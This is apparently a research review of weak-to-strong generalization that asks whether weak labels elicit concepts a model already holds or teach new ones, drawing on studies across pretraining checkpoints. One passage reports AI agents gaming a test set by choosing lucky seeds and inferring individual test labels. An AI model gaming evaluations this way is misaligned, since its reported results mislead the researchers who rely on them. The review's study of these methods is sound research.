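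Developers now use brief fine-tuning to track progress during training. *ZGCM-1* (2026) briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same data before testing it. Accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 35.8% at the end of general pretraining to 74.1% at the end of the next stage, although the last checkpoint went through the fine-tuning data three times and the earlier ones twice. Scores like these reflect both what a checkpoint already contained and how quickly it learns.

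### What a failed prompt leaves open

Labels may still elicit a concept from an early checkpoint that fails when prompted, so screening checkpoints by their answers can exclude useful ones. In the clearest example, Pythia-6.9B at step 512 chose between "is" and "are" at chance, yet a linear classifier trained on fewer than 320 correct labels, with the model frozen, told singular from plural subjects 93% of the time.

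The same caution applies to the choice of prompt. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that fine-tuning checkpoints on dialogue templates made them much better at handling its test prompts. A base model that has never seen a question format may fail because of the format, as OLMo-3 did with many facts it could already retrieve another way.

A failed prompt is still some evidence that the concept is absent, but the strength of that evidence depends on the task. For "himself" and "herself", the probe scored only 63% at step 512, and both the probe and the model's answers improved later, so the early prompts failed because little of the information was linearly available. Researchers who train checkpoints on weak labels therefore need to probe them as well as prompt them.

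## Weak labels on fully pretrained models: eliciting or teaching

Researchers first trained strong models on weak labels after pretraining had ended, and the elicitation account comes from those experiments. The results show that weak labels often work and that a model's own knowledge contributes a great deal. They show less clearly whether the labels drew out a concept the model already had or helped it build one during training.

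### PGR in three task families

Burns and colleagues tested base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They turned 22 language benchmarks into yes-or-no questions about subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. They also used chess puzzles, where the model names the best next move, and reward modeling, where it predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

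| Task family | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What raised PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | above 0.2 with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | higher PGR | confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some closely matched pairs | lower PGR | a chain of intermediate models |
| Reward modeling | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low | extra training on unlabeled dialogues |

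Nearly every student outperformed its supervisor. On chess, however, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model prompted without training on the weak labels. A strong model can lose some of its skill in training and still beat a poor supervisor, so a positive PGR does not prove that the labels elicited anything. Testing for elicitation also requires comparing the student with the prompted model.

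The confidence loss provides better evidence for elicitation. It trains the student on a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student predicts that it is true, which counts as 1. With α = 0.75, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This target trains the student towards "true" even though the supervisor's label favoured "false".

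With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding the extra term raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The term contains no new information about which answers are correct, so most of the improvement must come from what the student already tended to predict. It does use the outside fact that the classes in these benchmarks are balanced, since it moves the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as true.

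### Prompting, probing and fine-tuning

If a concept is salient, a model should need very little help to use it. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven language tasks by putting five correctly labeled examples in the prompt. This worked badly for most model sizes, but on many of the tasks it rivaled fine-tuning for the largest models. Weak labels in the prompt worked less well than correct ones, but for the largest models they still matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so in these cases the model must already have been able to do the task.

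To measure how linearly available the concepts were in the last layer, they next trained a linear probe on correct labels. Averaged over a subset of the language tasks, the probe reached 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. So the concepts were not fully linearly available in the last layer. The ten-point gap might come from information stored non-linearly or in earlier layers, or from something the model learned from the correct labels.

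Burns and colleagues also combined the two methods by fine-tuning the model on weak labels, freezing it, and then training a probe on correct labels. The probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%, so training on flawed labels had made the true concept easier to read out.

The weak labels may have elicited the concept by strengthening a signal that was already present. They may also have taught it, since most of the labels were correct and every weight could change. Or fine-tuning may have mainly taught the model the task's format, which led it to move the relevant information to the position where the probe reads it. Fine-tuning on shuffled labels before fitting the probe would help separate these explanations, since shuffled labels convey the format without the concept.

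For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues tried to increase salience without labels. They trained the student to predict the dialogue text, including the replies people had ranked worst, before giving it weak preference labels. PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. This training is close to a small extension of pretraining, and the gain suggests that predicting relevant text can prepare a model to learn from weak labels. But some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text may have included high-quality examples.

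### Human answers in the pretraining text

The same concern, called pretraining leakage, applies to the whole study. GPT-4's pretraining data very probably included science questions much like those in the benchmarks, with people's answers, so the results may not apply to abilities that no person has shown. Burns and colleagues suspected that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, which would weaken the evidence from five-example prompts.

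Burns and colleagues replied with an experiment on images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two DINO models, which learn from images without labels. The researchers froze the students and trained only a linear layer on top, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images.

| Student | Supervisor | Student after weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
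| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students had learned useful features without seeing a class label, and they were frozen, so those features were linearly available before training on the weak labels. This answers the narrow objection that weak labels work only when the model has already seen the answers in pretraining. The broader objection still stands. People can easily name the objects in these pictures, so the experiment does not show that weak labels can elicit a concept that people cannot recognize.

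### Replications on open models

EleutherAI's interpretability team repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. On four of their 25 datasets, every model was nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on all of the other 21. The team calculated PGR from AUC instead of accuracy so that a student could not raise it just by correcting a badly placed classification threshold.

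Attempts to improve on plain fine-tuning mostly failed. The confidence loss did better than the standard loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was too small to rule out chance. Relabeling the data with the trained student and then training a fresh copy did not help consistently.

The probe-based variants are the most relevant to linear availability. EleutherAI fitted two simple classifiers to the weak labels, using hidden states from the middle of the frozen student. One was a linear probe, and the other gave each example the majority label among its 50 nearest neighbors. EleutherAI used the classifiers' predictions as final answers, as replacement labels for training the student, and to filter out the tenth of examples where classifier and supervisor disagreed most. All three methods did worse overall than plain fine-tuning, though they did better on some datasets.

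If the true concept had been both linearly available and dominant in those hidden states, a strongly regularized probe should have found it despite the noise. The failure suggests that on many datasets fine-tuning did something a probe could not, or that the probe learned the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues got better results with frozen models, where linear output layers trained on weak labels followed the same trends as full fine-tuning, at somewhat lower accuracy. But their supervisors were also linear probes, and they used different models, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

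EleutherAI concluded that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported results that make this doubtful for other tasks. They used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base in judging chat replies, math solutions and code, and checked that memorized pretraining text was not enough to solve the tasks. Most standard methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2. Two researchers spent a week tuning four of these methods on the chat data and reached at most 0.23.

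Wen and colleagues then set nine AI agents to search for better methods. Within five days, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat with the same supervisor and student. Several of their methods used the student's hidden states to decide which weak labels to trust. One used Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which finds, without labels, a direction that gives confident, opposite scores to a claim and its denial. The method gave extra weight to examples where this direction agreed with the weak label, and reached a PGR of 0.93. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched the structure of the hidden states, and reached 0.75. EleutherAI had filtered in a similar way but removed only a tenth of the data.

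These figures probably overstate what the methods can do. The agents could score predictions on the test set as often as they liked, and some exploited this by selecting lucky random seeds or working out individual test labels. Transfer to new settings is a fairer test. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another, which depended on the student's answers before training, worked only on mathematics. Those answers were much weaker on code. On a production dataset with Claude Sonnet 4, a method of the same general kind gained half a point, within the noise, and Wen and colleagues traced the problem to weak preferences in the untrained model.

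The methods tended to fail where the strong model's own answers carried little signal. The elicitation account predicts this, since a method that relies on existing knowledge should fail when the model has little of it. The account also explains why a low PGR from plain fine-tuning is poor evidence that a concept is absent.

### When a second concept fits the labels better

An example with invented numbers, again about helpfulness and length, shows how the supervisor's errors can decide which linearly available concept a student learns.

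Suppose a dataset contains 100 chatbot replies, half of them helpful. Of the long replies, 40 are helpful and 10 are unhelpful. The student has one direction that perfectly separates helpful from unhelpful replies and another that perfectly separates long from short. In both cases below, the weak supervisor labels 80 of the 100 replies correctly.

| Supervisor's errors | Labels that helpfulness fits | Labels that length fits | Accuracy of the better-fitting rule |
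|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | about 68 | 100% |
| Supervisor labels every long reply "helpful" | 80 | 100 | 80% |

If the supervisor's 20 errors are random, the helpfulness direction fits 80 of the 100 labels, and no simple rule fits more. A student that learns this direction judges all 100 replies correctly, including the 20 its supervisor got wrong. If the errors depend on reply length, a classifier that uses length fits all 100 labels but is right about only 80 replies. A student that learns this classifier matches its supervisor exactly, so its PGR is 0, even though helpfulness was linearly available throughout.

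A probe with thousands of weights could also fit the random errors without a simple rule, by memorizing them. Regularization or a larger training set is needed to make this less likely. Neither reliably stops the probe from relying on length, because length is a simple rule that also predicts new weak labels.

Salience can still favor helpfulness for a while. EleutherAI compares salience to a Bayesian prior: the labels may support the supervisor's rule more strongly, but the student starts out favoring the true one. In the example, a student that uses helpfulness and correctly allows for 20% errors has a loss of 0.72 bits per label, while one that uses length has none. If the student initially favors helpfulness by 1,000 to 1, an advantage of about 10 bits, 14 labels are enough to cancel it, and more weak labels then make the result worse.

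Real students show a similar pattern. When Burns and colleagues paired large students with much weaker supervisors, accuracy measured against correct labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15, though finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones, which suggests that those errors did not follow a rule that was easy for large models to learn.

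Burns and colleagues also built close counterparts of the two cases in the table. They took a model's hidden states for science questions and trained each weak supervisor on only some of the numbers in them. The student could use all the numbers, so it could copy the supervisor exactly, and it ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. They then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves. Both conditions used the same hidden states, so linear availability cannot explain the difference.

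A more extreme test added the supervisor's opinion to each prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct," so the model could copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. The average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it. Human supervisors could pose a similar problem, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and a future model may imitate human errors far more easily than today's models imitate a small network's errors.

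In the mathematical model of *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), the student relies less on a misleading feature than its supervisor does, provided the feature misleads equally often in both models' training data. The student's advantage grows as the two models' features become less alike.

### Features more salient than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens in Llama 3.1 8B when a dataset contains a distracting feature. It studies methods that use no task labels, such as CCS, and methods that learn from correct labels on a much easier task, such as comparing the sizes of two numbers. With so little guidance, the outcome depends heavily on which features stand out in the model.

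Each example in their mathematics data paired a correct and an incorrect solution to a school problem. They then altered the example to favor or mark one solution at random, so the added feature carried no information about which was correct. The other two datasets contained statements from a fact-checking website and comments from a news site.

| Data | Concept wanted | Competing feature | Result |
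|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | correct solution | a professor's stated opinion | most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| School mathematics | correct solution | extra punctuation | most stayed within 5 points |
| School mathematics | correct solution | changed verb tense | most stayed within 2 points |
| Political statements | factual accuracy | left or right leaning | nearly all methods tracked political leaning more closely |
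| News comments | sexual explicitness | toxicity | nearly all tracked toxicity about as closely or more so |

Naming the wanted concept in the prompt made little difference. Every method tracked political leaning when the prompt named it, and nearly all still tracked political leaning when the prompt named factual accuracy instead. The exceptions were methods that combined many directions from the hidden states, but these did not avoid the toxicity problem. On the news comments, only one method avoided it, by repeatedly relabeling the examples in its own prompt.

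A harder dataset contained sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with equal numbers of safe and malicious examples, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to distracting features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so length was not a useful clue, but it could still mislead these methods.

The results support the general point that a more prominent concept can displace an available one. However, Canavan and colleagues inferred from the damage the professor's opinion did that it was more salient than verb tense, so salience does not independently explain that damage. A separate measure of salience, such as how much each feature makes the hidden states vary, would make the explanation testable.

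They also left out weak-to-strong training, which might work better with some of these features. In the mathematics data, the professor favors the correct solution only half the time. Weak labels that are 80% correct, with errors unrelated to the professor, would match the professor's opinion on only about half the examples, so a student could not predict the labels well by following that opinion. Weak-to-strong training is at risk when the supervisor itself relies on the feature, because a supervisor swayed by professors would pass that bias on through its labels.

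### How much information the labels supply

Eliciting and teaching can both raise accuracy from the same starting point, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Knowing the training method is not enough either, because fine-tuning on examples can both elicit and teach (*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, 2026).

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure how much useful information a model takes from its labels. Before each label, they record the model's loss, which equals the number of bits needed to encode that label using the model's predictions. The model then trains on the label and moves to the next. The excess description length (EDL) is

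EDL = (sum of the losses before each update) − n · (final loss on test data)

where n is the number of labels. If four labels cost 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, and the final model's test loss is 0.2 bits per label, the EDL is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 bits. For labels with no learnable pattern it is zero on average.

On this account, elicitation takes few bits, and from the start each example adds less information than the one before. A single example may be enough to show a model which of its existing skills to apply. Teaching takes many more bits, and the information gained per example can rise at first, for instance when a task has several parts and the model needs most of them before it can generalize.

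The strongest support comes from an experiment by Donoway and colleagues that controlled what the model knew. They report that teaching a model multiplication in advance shifted a later task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern and reduced the information the task required by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) also reports that a few bits from one example can often produce much of a model's best performance when the model already has the capability.

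Restricting how much of the model can change gives similar evidence. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the performance gap. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits. That seems too small to contain a complex skill, so most of the skill must lie in the weights that stayed fixed.

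Weak labels complicate measurement with EDL, which assumes that training and test labels come from the same source. If both come from the weak supervisor, a student that learns the supervisor's preference for long replies will appear to have absorbed useful information. Testing on correct labels would avoid this, but the proof that EDL is never negative on average would no longer apply.

### Already known or easily learned

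Even a perfect measure of the information in the labels would not fully settle whether they elicited a concept or taught it. Suppose a fully pretrained model learns to recognize sarcasm from 50 weak labels. It may have represented sarcasm since early in pretraining, or it may have represented praise and bad outcomes separately until fine-tuning combined them into a sarcasm detector within a few updates. In both cases, the labels supply little information and the model quickly outperforms its supervisor.

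A probe on the frozen model can show whether sarcasm was linearly available before fine-tuning. If it was not and the student later succeeds, fine-tuning could have made non-linearly encoded information accessible, or it could have built the concept. Even when the probe finds a sarcasm direction, it does not show that the student needed it, because fine-tuning could have found another way to produce the same answers.

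The strong ceiling has the same ambiguity. Burns and colleagues describe it as everything the strong model knows, but training on correct labels can also teach the model new things. When a student falls short of its ceiling, with a PGR of 0.5 for example, the weak labels may have failed to elicit existing knowledge, or the correct labels may have added knowledge to the ceiling model.

Comparing finished models of different sizes does not resolve whether weak labels elicit a concept or teach it, because the models differ in capacity, features and how readily they learn, as well as in what they have already learned. Finished models also cannot show whether weak labels would have worked before the concept became linearly available, because they come only from the end of training. Testing that requires weak-label training on checkpoints from one pretraining run, as Yao and colleagues did with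 Pythia and OLMo.

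## Training on weak labels at hundreds of checkpoints

Yao and colleagues trained 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B on weak labels. Training each checkpoint on two datasets with five random seeds produced about 4,700 student models and took months of computing.

Training on weak labels failed at the earliest Pythia checkpoints, worked increasingly well at later ones, and then stopped improving. Checkpoints where a linear probe was accurate also tended to produce accurate students. Yao and colleagues conclude that weak labels start to work once pretraining has made the concept linearly separable. Their curves are directly relevant to this claim, but several simpler explanations would produce much the same curves.

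### How each student learned

Each example has a user message and two chatbot replies, one marked as better. The helpfulness examples are single-turn dialogues from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between replies. The harmlessness examples come from CAI-Harmless, which *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes as an improved version of HH-RLHF. Yao and colleagues largely followed that paper's set-up.

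They divided each dataset into three sets of 4,000 examples: one with correct labels for training the supervisor (such as Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B), one for the supervisor to label, and one for testing both models.

A linear layer converts the model's hidden state for each reply into a score, s. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, the probability that reply A is better than reply B is

P(A is better) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

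If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. In that paper, the weak labels are the supervisor's probabilities, so the student learns which reply the supervisor preferred and how confident it was.

Each student trained on its 4,000 weak labels once, in batches of 16, for 250 updates. A single pass gives it less opportunity to memorize the supervisor's mistakes.

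### When weak labels began to work

On the helpfulness data, students from about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. Fifteen out of 154 sounds like a tenth of pretraining, but Pythia's checkpoints are much closer together at the start. The schedule in the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia 6.9b* gives these dates:

| Pythia checkpoints | Last step | Tokens | Share of pretraining |
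|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 | 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% |
| First 15 | 4,000 | 8.4 billion | 2.8% |
| First 50 | 39,000 | 81.8 billion | 27% |
| All 154 | 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

Weak labels failed until about 8.4 billion tokens, and the next checkpoint, step 5,000, comes after 10.5 billion. On the harmlessness data, accuracy went through the same stages of failure, rise and plateau.

The OLMo results are harder to date. Yao and colleagues write that they used the first 100 checkpoints and then every fifth one up to the 962nd, which would give about 270 checkpoints instead of 317. The original OLMo 7B also has fewer than 600 checkpoints, since Ai2 trained it on 2.5 trillion tokens and saved it every 1,000 steps.

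They may have used a later version. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B April 2024* (2024) describes a run of 2.05 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million. If Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, that run would have roughly 1,000 checkpoints. The first 50 OLMo checkpoints could therefore cover about 220 billion tokens or half as many, depending on which version they used.

### A larger student with less training

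The supervisor stayed the same while the student came from successively later checkpoints. If the supervisor was the finished Pythia-1B, it had seen 300 billion tokens, whereas the 6.9B student had seen 8.4 billion at step 4,000.

Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of pretraining compute. By that measure, the student at step 4,000 had received about a fifth of its supervisor's compute, and it matched the supervisor only at around step 21,000. OLMo-1B trained on 3 trillion tokens, so OLMo-7B would match its compute after about 430 billion tokens, more than any of OLMo-7B's first 50 checkpoints had been trained on.

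At the earliest checkpoints, the "strong" student was larger than its supervisor but probably not more capable, so its failure is unsurprising regardless of what it represented about helpfulness. The early success is more surprising, because if students overtook the supervisor soon after step 4,000, they did so with about a quarter of its compute. These preferences may depend largely on features that form early, such as vocabulary or length, or the supervisor may not have been very good.

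The step at which weak labels appear to start working also depends on the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose students from steps 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 score 54%, 57%, 61% and 64%. They first outperform a supervisor with 56% accuracy at step 4,000, but don't outperform one with 63% accuracy until step 16,000. This example holds the students' scores fixed. In practice, a more accurate supervisor also supplies cleaner labels, which should raise those scores, so the step could come earlier or later.

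With 40,000 weak labels instead of 4,000, Pythia's students might have started to beat their supervisor earlier in pretraining. When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on correct labels, more examples let less capable checkpoints succeed.

### Weak labels or any labels

An early checkpoint may fail because it can't learn the task even from correct labels. Suppose a supervisor scores 62% and a student trained on its labels scores 55%. If the same checkpoint reaches only 56% with correct labels, the errors in the weak labels lower its accuracy by just one point. If it reaches 68% with correct labels, the checkpoint can learn the task and the weak labels are the problem.

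Telling these cases apart requires a strong ceiling for every checkpoint. Yao and colleagues trained ceiling models, but they plot only the student's and supervisor's accuracy. They argue mathematically that learning from correct labels also fails when a model starts from random weights, so they would presumably expect the first case.

Their probes, which were also trained on correct labels, support that expectation. Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then levelled off, much as student accuracy did. If early checkpoints were poor at learning from correct labels, the experiment shows when the task becomes learnable and provides less evidence about weak labels in particular.

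### Frozen or fine-tuned

The paper's conflicting descriptions of the students, as frozen in the main text and fine-tuned in the appendix, imply different experiments.

With a frozen model, the only trainable part is the linear layer, whose score for a reply is s = w·h + b. Subtracting the scores of two replies gives

s(A) − s(B) = w·(h(A) − h(B))

The student is then a linear classifier of differences between hidden states. The probe is also a linear classifier of last-layer hidden states, although Yao and colleagues describe it as classifying single texts instead of pairs. The other main difference is that the probe learns from correct labels and the student from noisy ones. When hidden states separate the concept well, both should do well, so the setup nearly guarantees a high correlation between them. That correlation would show that a linear classifier can tolerate noisy labels, but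 not what happens when all the weights can change.

With fine-tuning, the correlation is an empirical finding, since the student could have succeeded without a good probe. But success would be weaker evidence of elicitation, because the student might have learned part of the concept during the 250 updates.

The learning rate and the computing time both suggest fine-tuning. The learning rate was 0.00001, the same as in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, which fine-tuned its models with the Adam optimizer. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update, so a weight could move by about 0.0025 over 250 updates. That is a low learning rate for a linear layer trained by itself, though small changes to 4,096 weights can add up. Fine-tuning would also help explain the months of computing, because a frozen model has to process each reply only once, and every seed can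 then reuse the stored hidden states.

Yao and colleagues also describe weak-label training as a non-linear form of probing, which fits fine-tuning better than training a linear layer on a frozen model. They probably changed all the weights, but knowing for certain would require checking their code.

It is also unclear which models were probed. The text describes probes on pretrained checkpoints, but the graph captions refer to the probe accuracy of "each weak-to-strong model". If the probes used students that had already been fine-tuned, their scores would partly reflect the weak-label training they are supposed to predict.

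### What the correlations measure

Yao and colleagues compared how well last-layer probe accuracy and evaluation loss predict student accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. Evaluation loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for, and Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the checkpoints' rank order on each measure. The sign of the rank correlation is reversed for loss, since a lower loss is better.

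| Model and data | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-6.9B, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| OLMo-7B, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| OLMo-7B, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Yao and colleagues call the probe a substantially better predictor than loss. By R², the probe is better in three of the four cases, and loss does equally well in the fourth, OLMo on helpfulness. By rank correlation, the probe is better in every case except OLMo on harmlessness.

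The probe's advantage over loss is also much smaller when measured by rank correlation. The probe's average R² is 0.64, against 0.36 for loss, while the average rank correlations are 0.60 and 0.52. This may be partly because loss falls steeply in the first few hundred steps, when all students perform poorly, and changes slowly afterwards. A straight line fits the relationship between loss and student performance badly, even if loss puts the checkpoints in roughly the right order.

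The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints is a larger problem. Eleven of the first 50 fall within the first 512 steps, so more than a fifth of the data points come from less than half a percent of pretraining. The other 39 extend to step 39,000.

In a sample like this, a simple before-and-after difference can produce a high correlation. Suppose probe and student accuracy are both nine percentage points higher at 35 later checkpoints than at 15 early ones. If the two measures are uncorrelated within each group, and each has a standard deviation of two points there, the expected R² is about 0.66 and the expected rank correlation is 0.63. For Pythia on helpfulness, the actual figures are 0.66 and 0.60.

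The real data may not look like this, but the published correlations for helpfulness don't rule it out. Even the rank correlation of 0.76 for harmlessness is close to the 0.75 that two such groups of 25 checkpoints would give with no correlation within either group. OLMo's rank correlation of 0.66 on helpfulness is harder to explain this way. Its checkpoints are billions of tokens apart from the start, so only a few would belong to the early group unless weak labels failed for much longer than in Pythia. In OLMo, the probe and the student may have improved together over a longer period.

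The p-values, as low as 10⁻²⁵, overstate the strength of the evidence. They are calculated as if the 50 checkpoints were independent observations, but consecutive checkpoints share nearly all their training. Any two quantities that rise during pretraining will correlate, whether or not one depends on the other. A more demanding test would remove the overall trend and check whether checkpoints with unusually good probes for their stage of training also produce unusually good students.

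Correlation also doesn't establish the order of events. If the probe passed its threshold at step 1,000 and weak labels began to work at step 5,000, the two curves could still correlate strongly. Yao and colleagues don't give an onset step for the probe, so their results can't show whether weak labels start to work when the concept becomes linearly available or some time later.

### Is the rise a phase transition?

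Yao and colleagues say that weak-to-strong generalization emerges through a phase transition, which in physics is an abrupt change at a critical value, as when water freezes. Their mathematical model has such a critical value, but they write that the language models' performance "progressively improves" before it levels off, which describes a gradual change.

Judging a student by whether it outperforms a fixed supervisor can make a gradual change look abrupt. If the supervisor scores 60%, a student that improves from 59% to 61% switches from failure to success, even though its accuracy has barely changed.

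The choice of horizontal axis can also mislead readers. The 15 failures take up almost a tenth of the graph's width if the axis numbers Pythia's checkpoints from 1 to 154, but less than 3% if it shows tokens, in which case the rise begins almost at the left edge. They take up more than half the width if the axis shows steps on a logarithmic scale.

Comparing models of different sizes would be a better test for a phase transition. Physical phase transitions become sharper as the system grows, so a similar transition in language models might take up a smaller share of training in larger models. Pythia comes in eight sizes, so researchers could compare how quickly student accuracy rises in each. Until someone does, "gradual emergence" is the safer description.

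### Why later checkpoints fluctuate

After the rise, student accuracy fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next without a lasting trend. Yao and colleagues attribute this to noise in the weak labels. Such noise could limit student accuracy, but it doesn't easily explain the fluctuation. The supervisor is fixed, so if every checkpoint received the same labels, the label errors were also the same.

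The probes are stronger evidence against this explanation. Their accuracy also fluctuated in later pretraining even though they were trained on correct labels, so something other than weak-label noise must contribute. Possible causes include small random differences between training runs and real changes in the model.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (May 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues reported far larger swings between neighbouring checkpoints. They studied two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Apertus, another open model family. In most of their tests, the examples in the prompt fit both a real task and a shortcut. In one, the answers to three sums are 1, 2 and 3. For the next sum, "68 − 60", the model can work out the answer, 8, or continue the sequence with 4.

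On this test, OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, because it switched to the shortcut and then back.

Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations:

- On ten standard datasets without a competing shortcut, accuracy changed smoothly.
- The model's probabilities swung as well as its accuracy, so the cause was not just a small change near a cut-off.
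- One extra training step on a random document barely changed the answers, even at a high learning rate.
- Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

They propose that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training text determines which one prevails. To test this, they continued pretraining one checkpoint on text chosen to favor either the real task or the shortcut. Each selection made the model's behavior more stable in the intended direction, while with randomly chosen text it kept fluctuating. This supports their explanation, but the experiment was small and used only one test and one model.

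Weak labels can create the same kind of competition, since they may fit both the intended concept and a rule behind the supervisor's errors. In a similar test, the prompt gives obviously true and obviously false claims, so the examples fit "is true" and "sounds true" equally well. The model then classifies surprising truths and common misconceptions, where the two rules give different answers. The rule it followed again changed between checkpoints.

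A student could similarly learn helpfulness at one checkpoint and the supervisor's preference for length at the next, even if both concepts were linearly available throughout. A probe trained on correct labels might score almost the same at both checkpoints, because the correct labels favor helpfulness. The concepts' salience would have changed without any change in their availability.

The swings also appeared after fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned checkpoints on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, then asked which city it was. In another, they trained checkpoints to write insecure code and measured whether harmful behavior spread to unrelated questions. In both experiments, how far the training generalized varied from checkpoint to checkpoint. The researchers suspect that the necessary representations break and recover during pretraining, but they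 did not probe for these representations.

A later checkpoint may even be a worse starting point for fine-tuning. The team used its prompt tests to select OLMo 3 32B checkpoints at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned both on mathematics. The earlier checkpoint did much better than the later one on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint.

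These results don't show that the same process caused the fluctuations in Pythia and the older OLMo, because Wen and colleagues chose tasks with a tempting shortcut and did no weak-to-strong training. Ordinary tasks gave smooth curves, and judging helpfulness may be more like those tasks. Across Wen and colleagues' checkpoints, results on two film-review datasets had a correlation of only 0.43, and results on sentiment and topic tasks had a correlation below 0.1. A checkpoint that generalizes well on one task may therefore do badly on another.

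Yao and colleagues' existing data could help identify the cause of a dip. If it comes from the checkpoint, all five seeds should show it. If the probe's performance drops at the same time, the concept has probably become harder to read. If only the student's performance drops, the weak labels may have led it to learn a different rule. Brief dips could be missing from the later OLMo results, though, because sampling every fifth checkpoint leaves gaps of up to 22 billion tokens. For comparison, the collapse on the arithmetic test was over within 40 billion.

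### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Almost every ability improves during pretraining, so one rising curve can't show which improvement made weak labels work. Following several concepts through the same run would help. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could read subject number by step 512, while the truth probe did not pass an AUC of 0.70 until step 20,000. If linear availability matters, weak labels should work for subject number well before they work for truth. If the model only needs to get better at learning in general, weak labels should start to work for both at about the same stage.

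Researchers could try this on the existing Pythia checkpoints, but the results would not be decisive. Subject number may be easier to teach as well as quicker to form, so fine-tuning might work on it at earlier checkpoints even if it taught the model the concept rather than eliciting it.

A stronger experiment would control when the model learns the relevant facts. Researchers could invent several thousand animals, decide at random which are venomous, and write short texts that reveal this indirectly, for example by describing what happened to people who were bitten. They would then pretrain two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy would get the animal texts around step 1,000 and the other around step 5,000.

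At each checkpoint, the weak labels would cover half of the animals, and the test would use the other half. Because the assignment is random, the labels carry no information about the test animals, so a student that beats chance on them must be using what it learned in pretraining. This split removes most of the ambiguity between eliciting and teaching. Fine-tuning could still teach the student how to use its knowledge, but not which test animals are venomous.

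The two copies would then distinguish between three possible requirements for weak labels to work:

| Requirement | Copy that sees the texts later | Fine-tuned student compared with probe |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is linearly available | Weak labels start to work later | Student succeeds no earlier than the probe |
| The facts are stored in any usable form | Weak labels start to work later | Student can succeed before the probe |
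| The model is mature enough to learn from labels | Weak labels start to work at about the same step in both copies | No fixed order |

The last row assumes that the model reaches the necessary maturity after both copies have seen the texts. If it matured earlier, the copies would differ under all three accounts, and the experiment would need later insertion dates.

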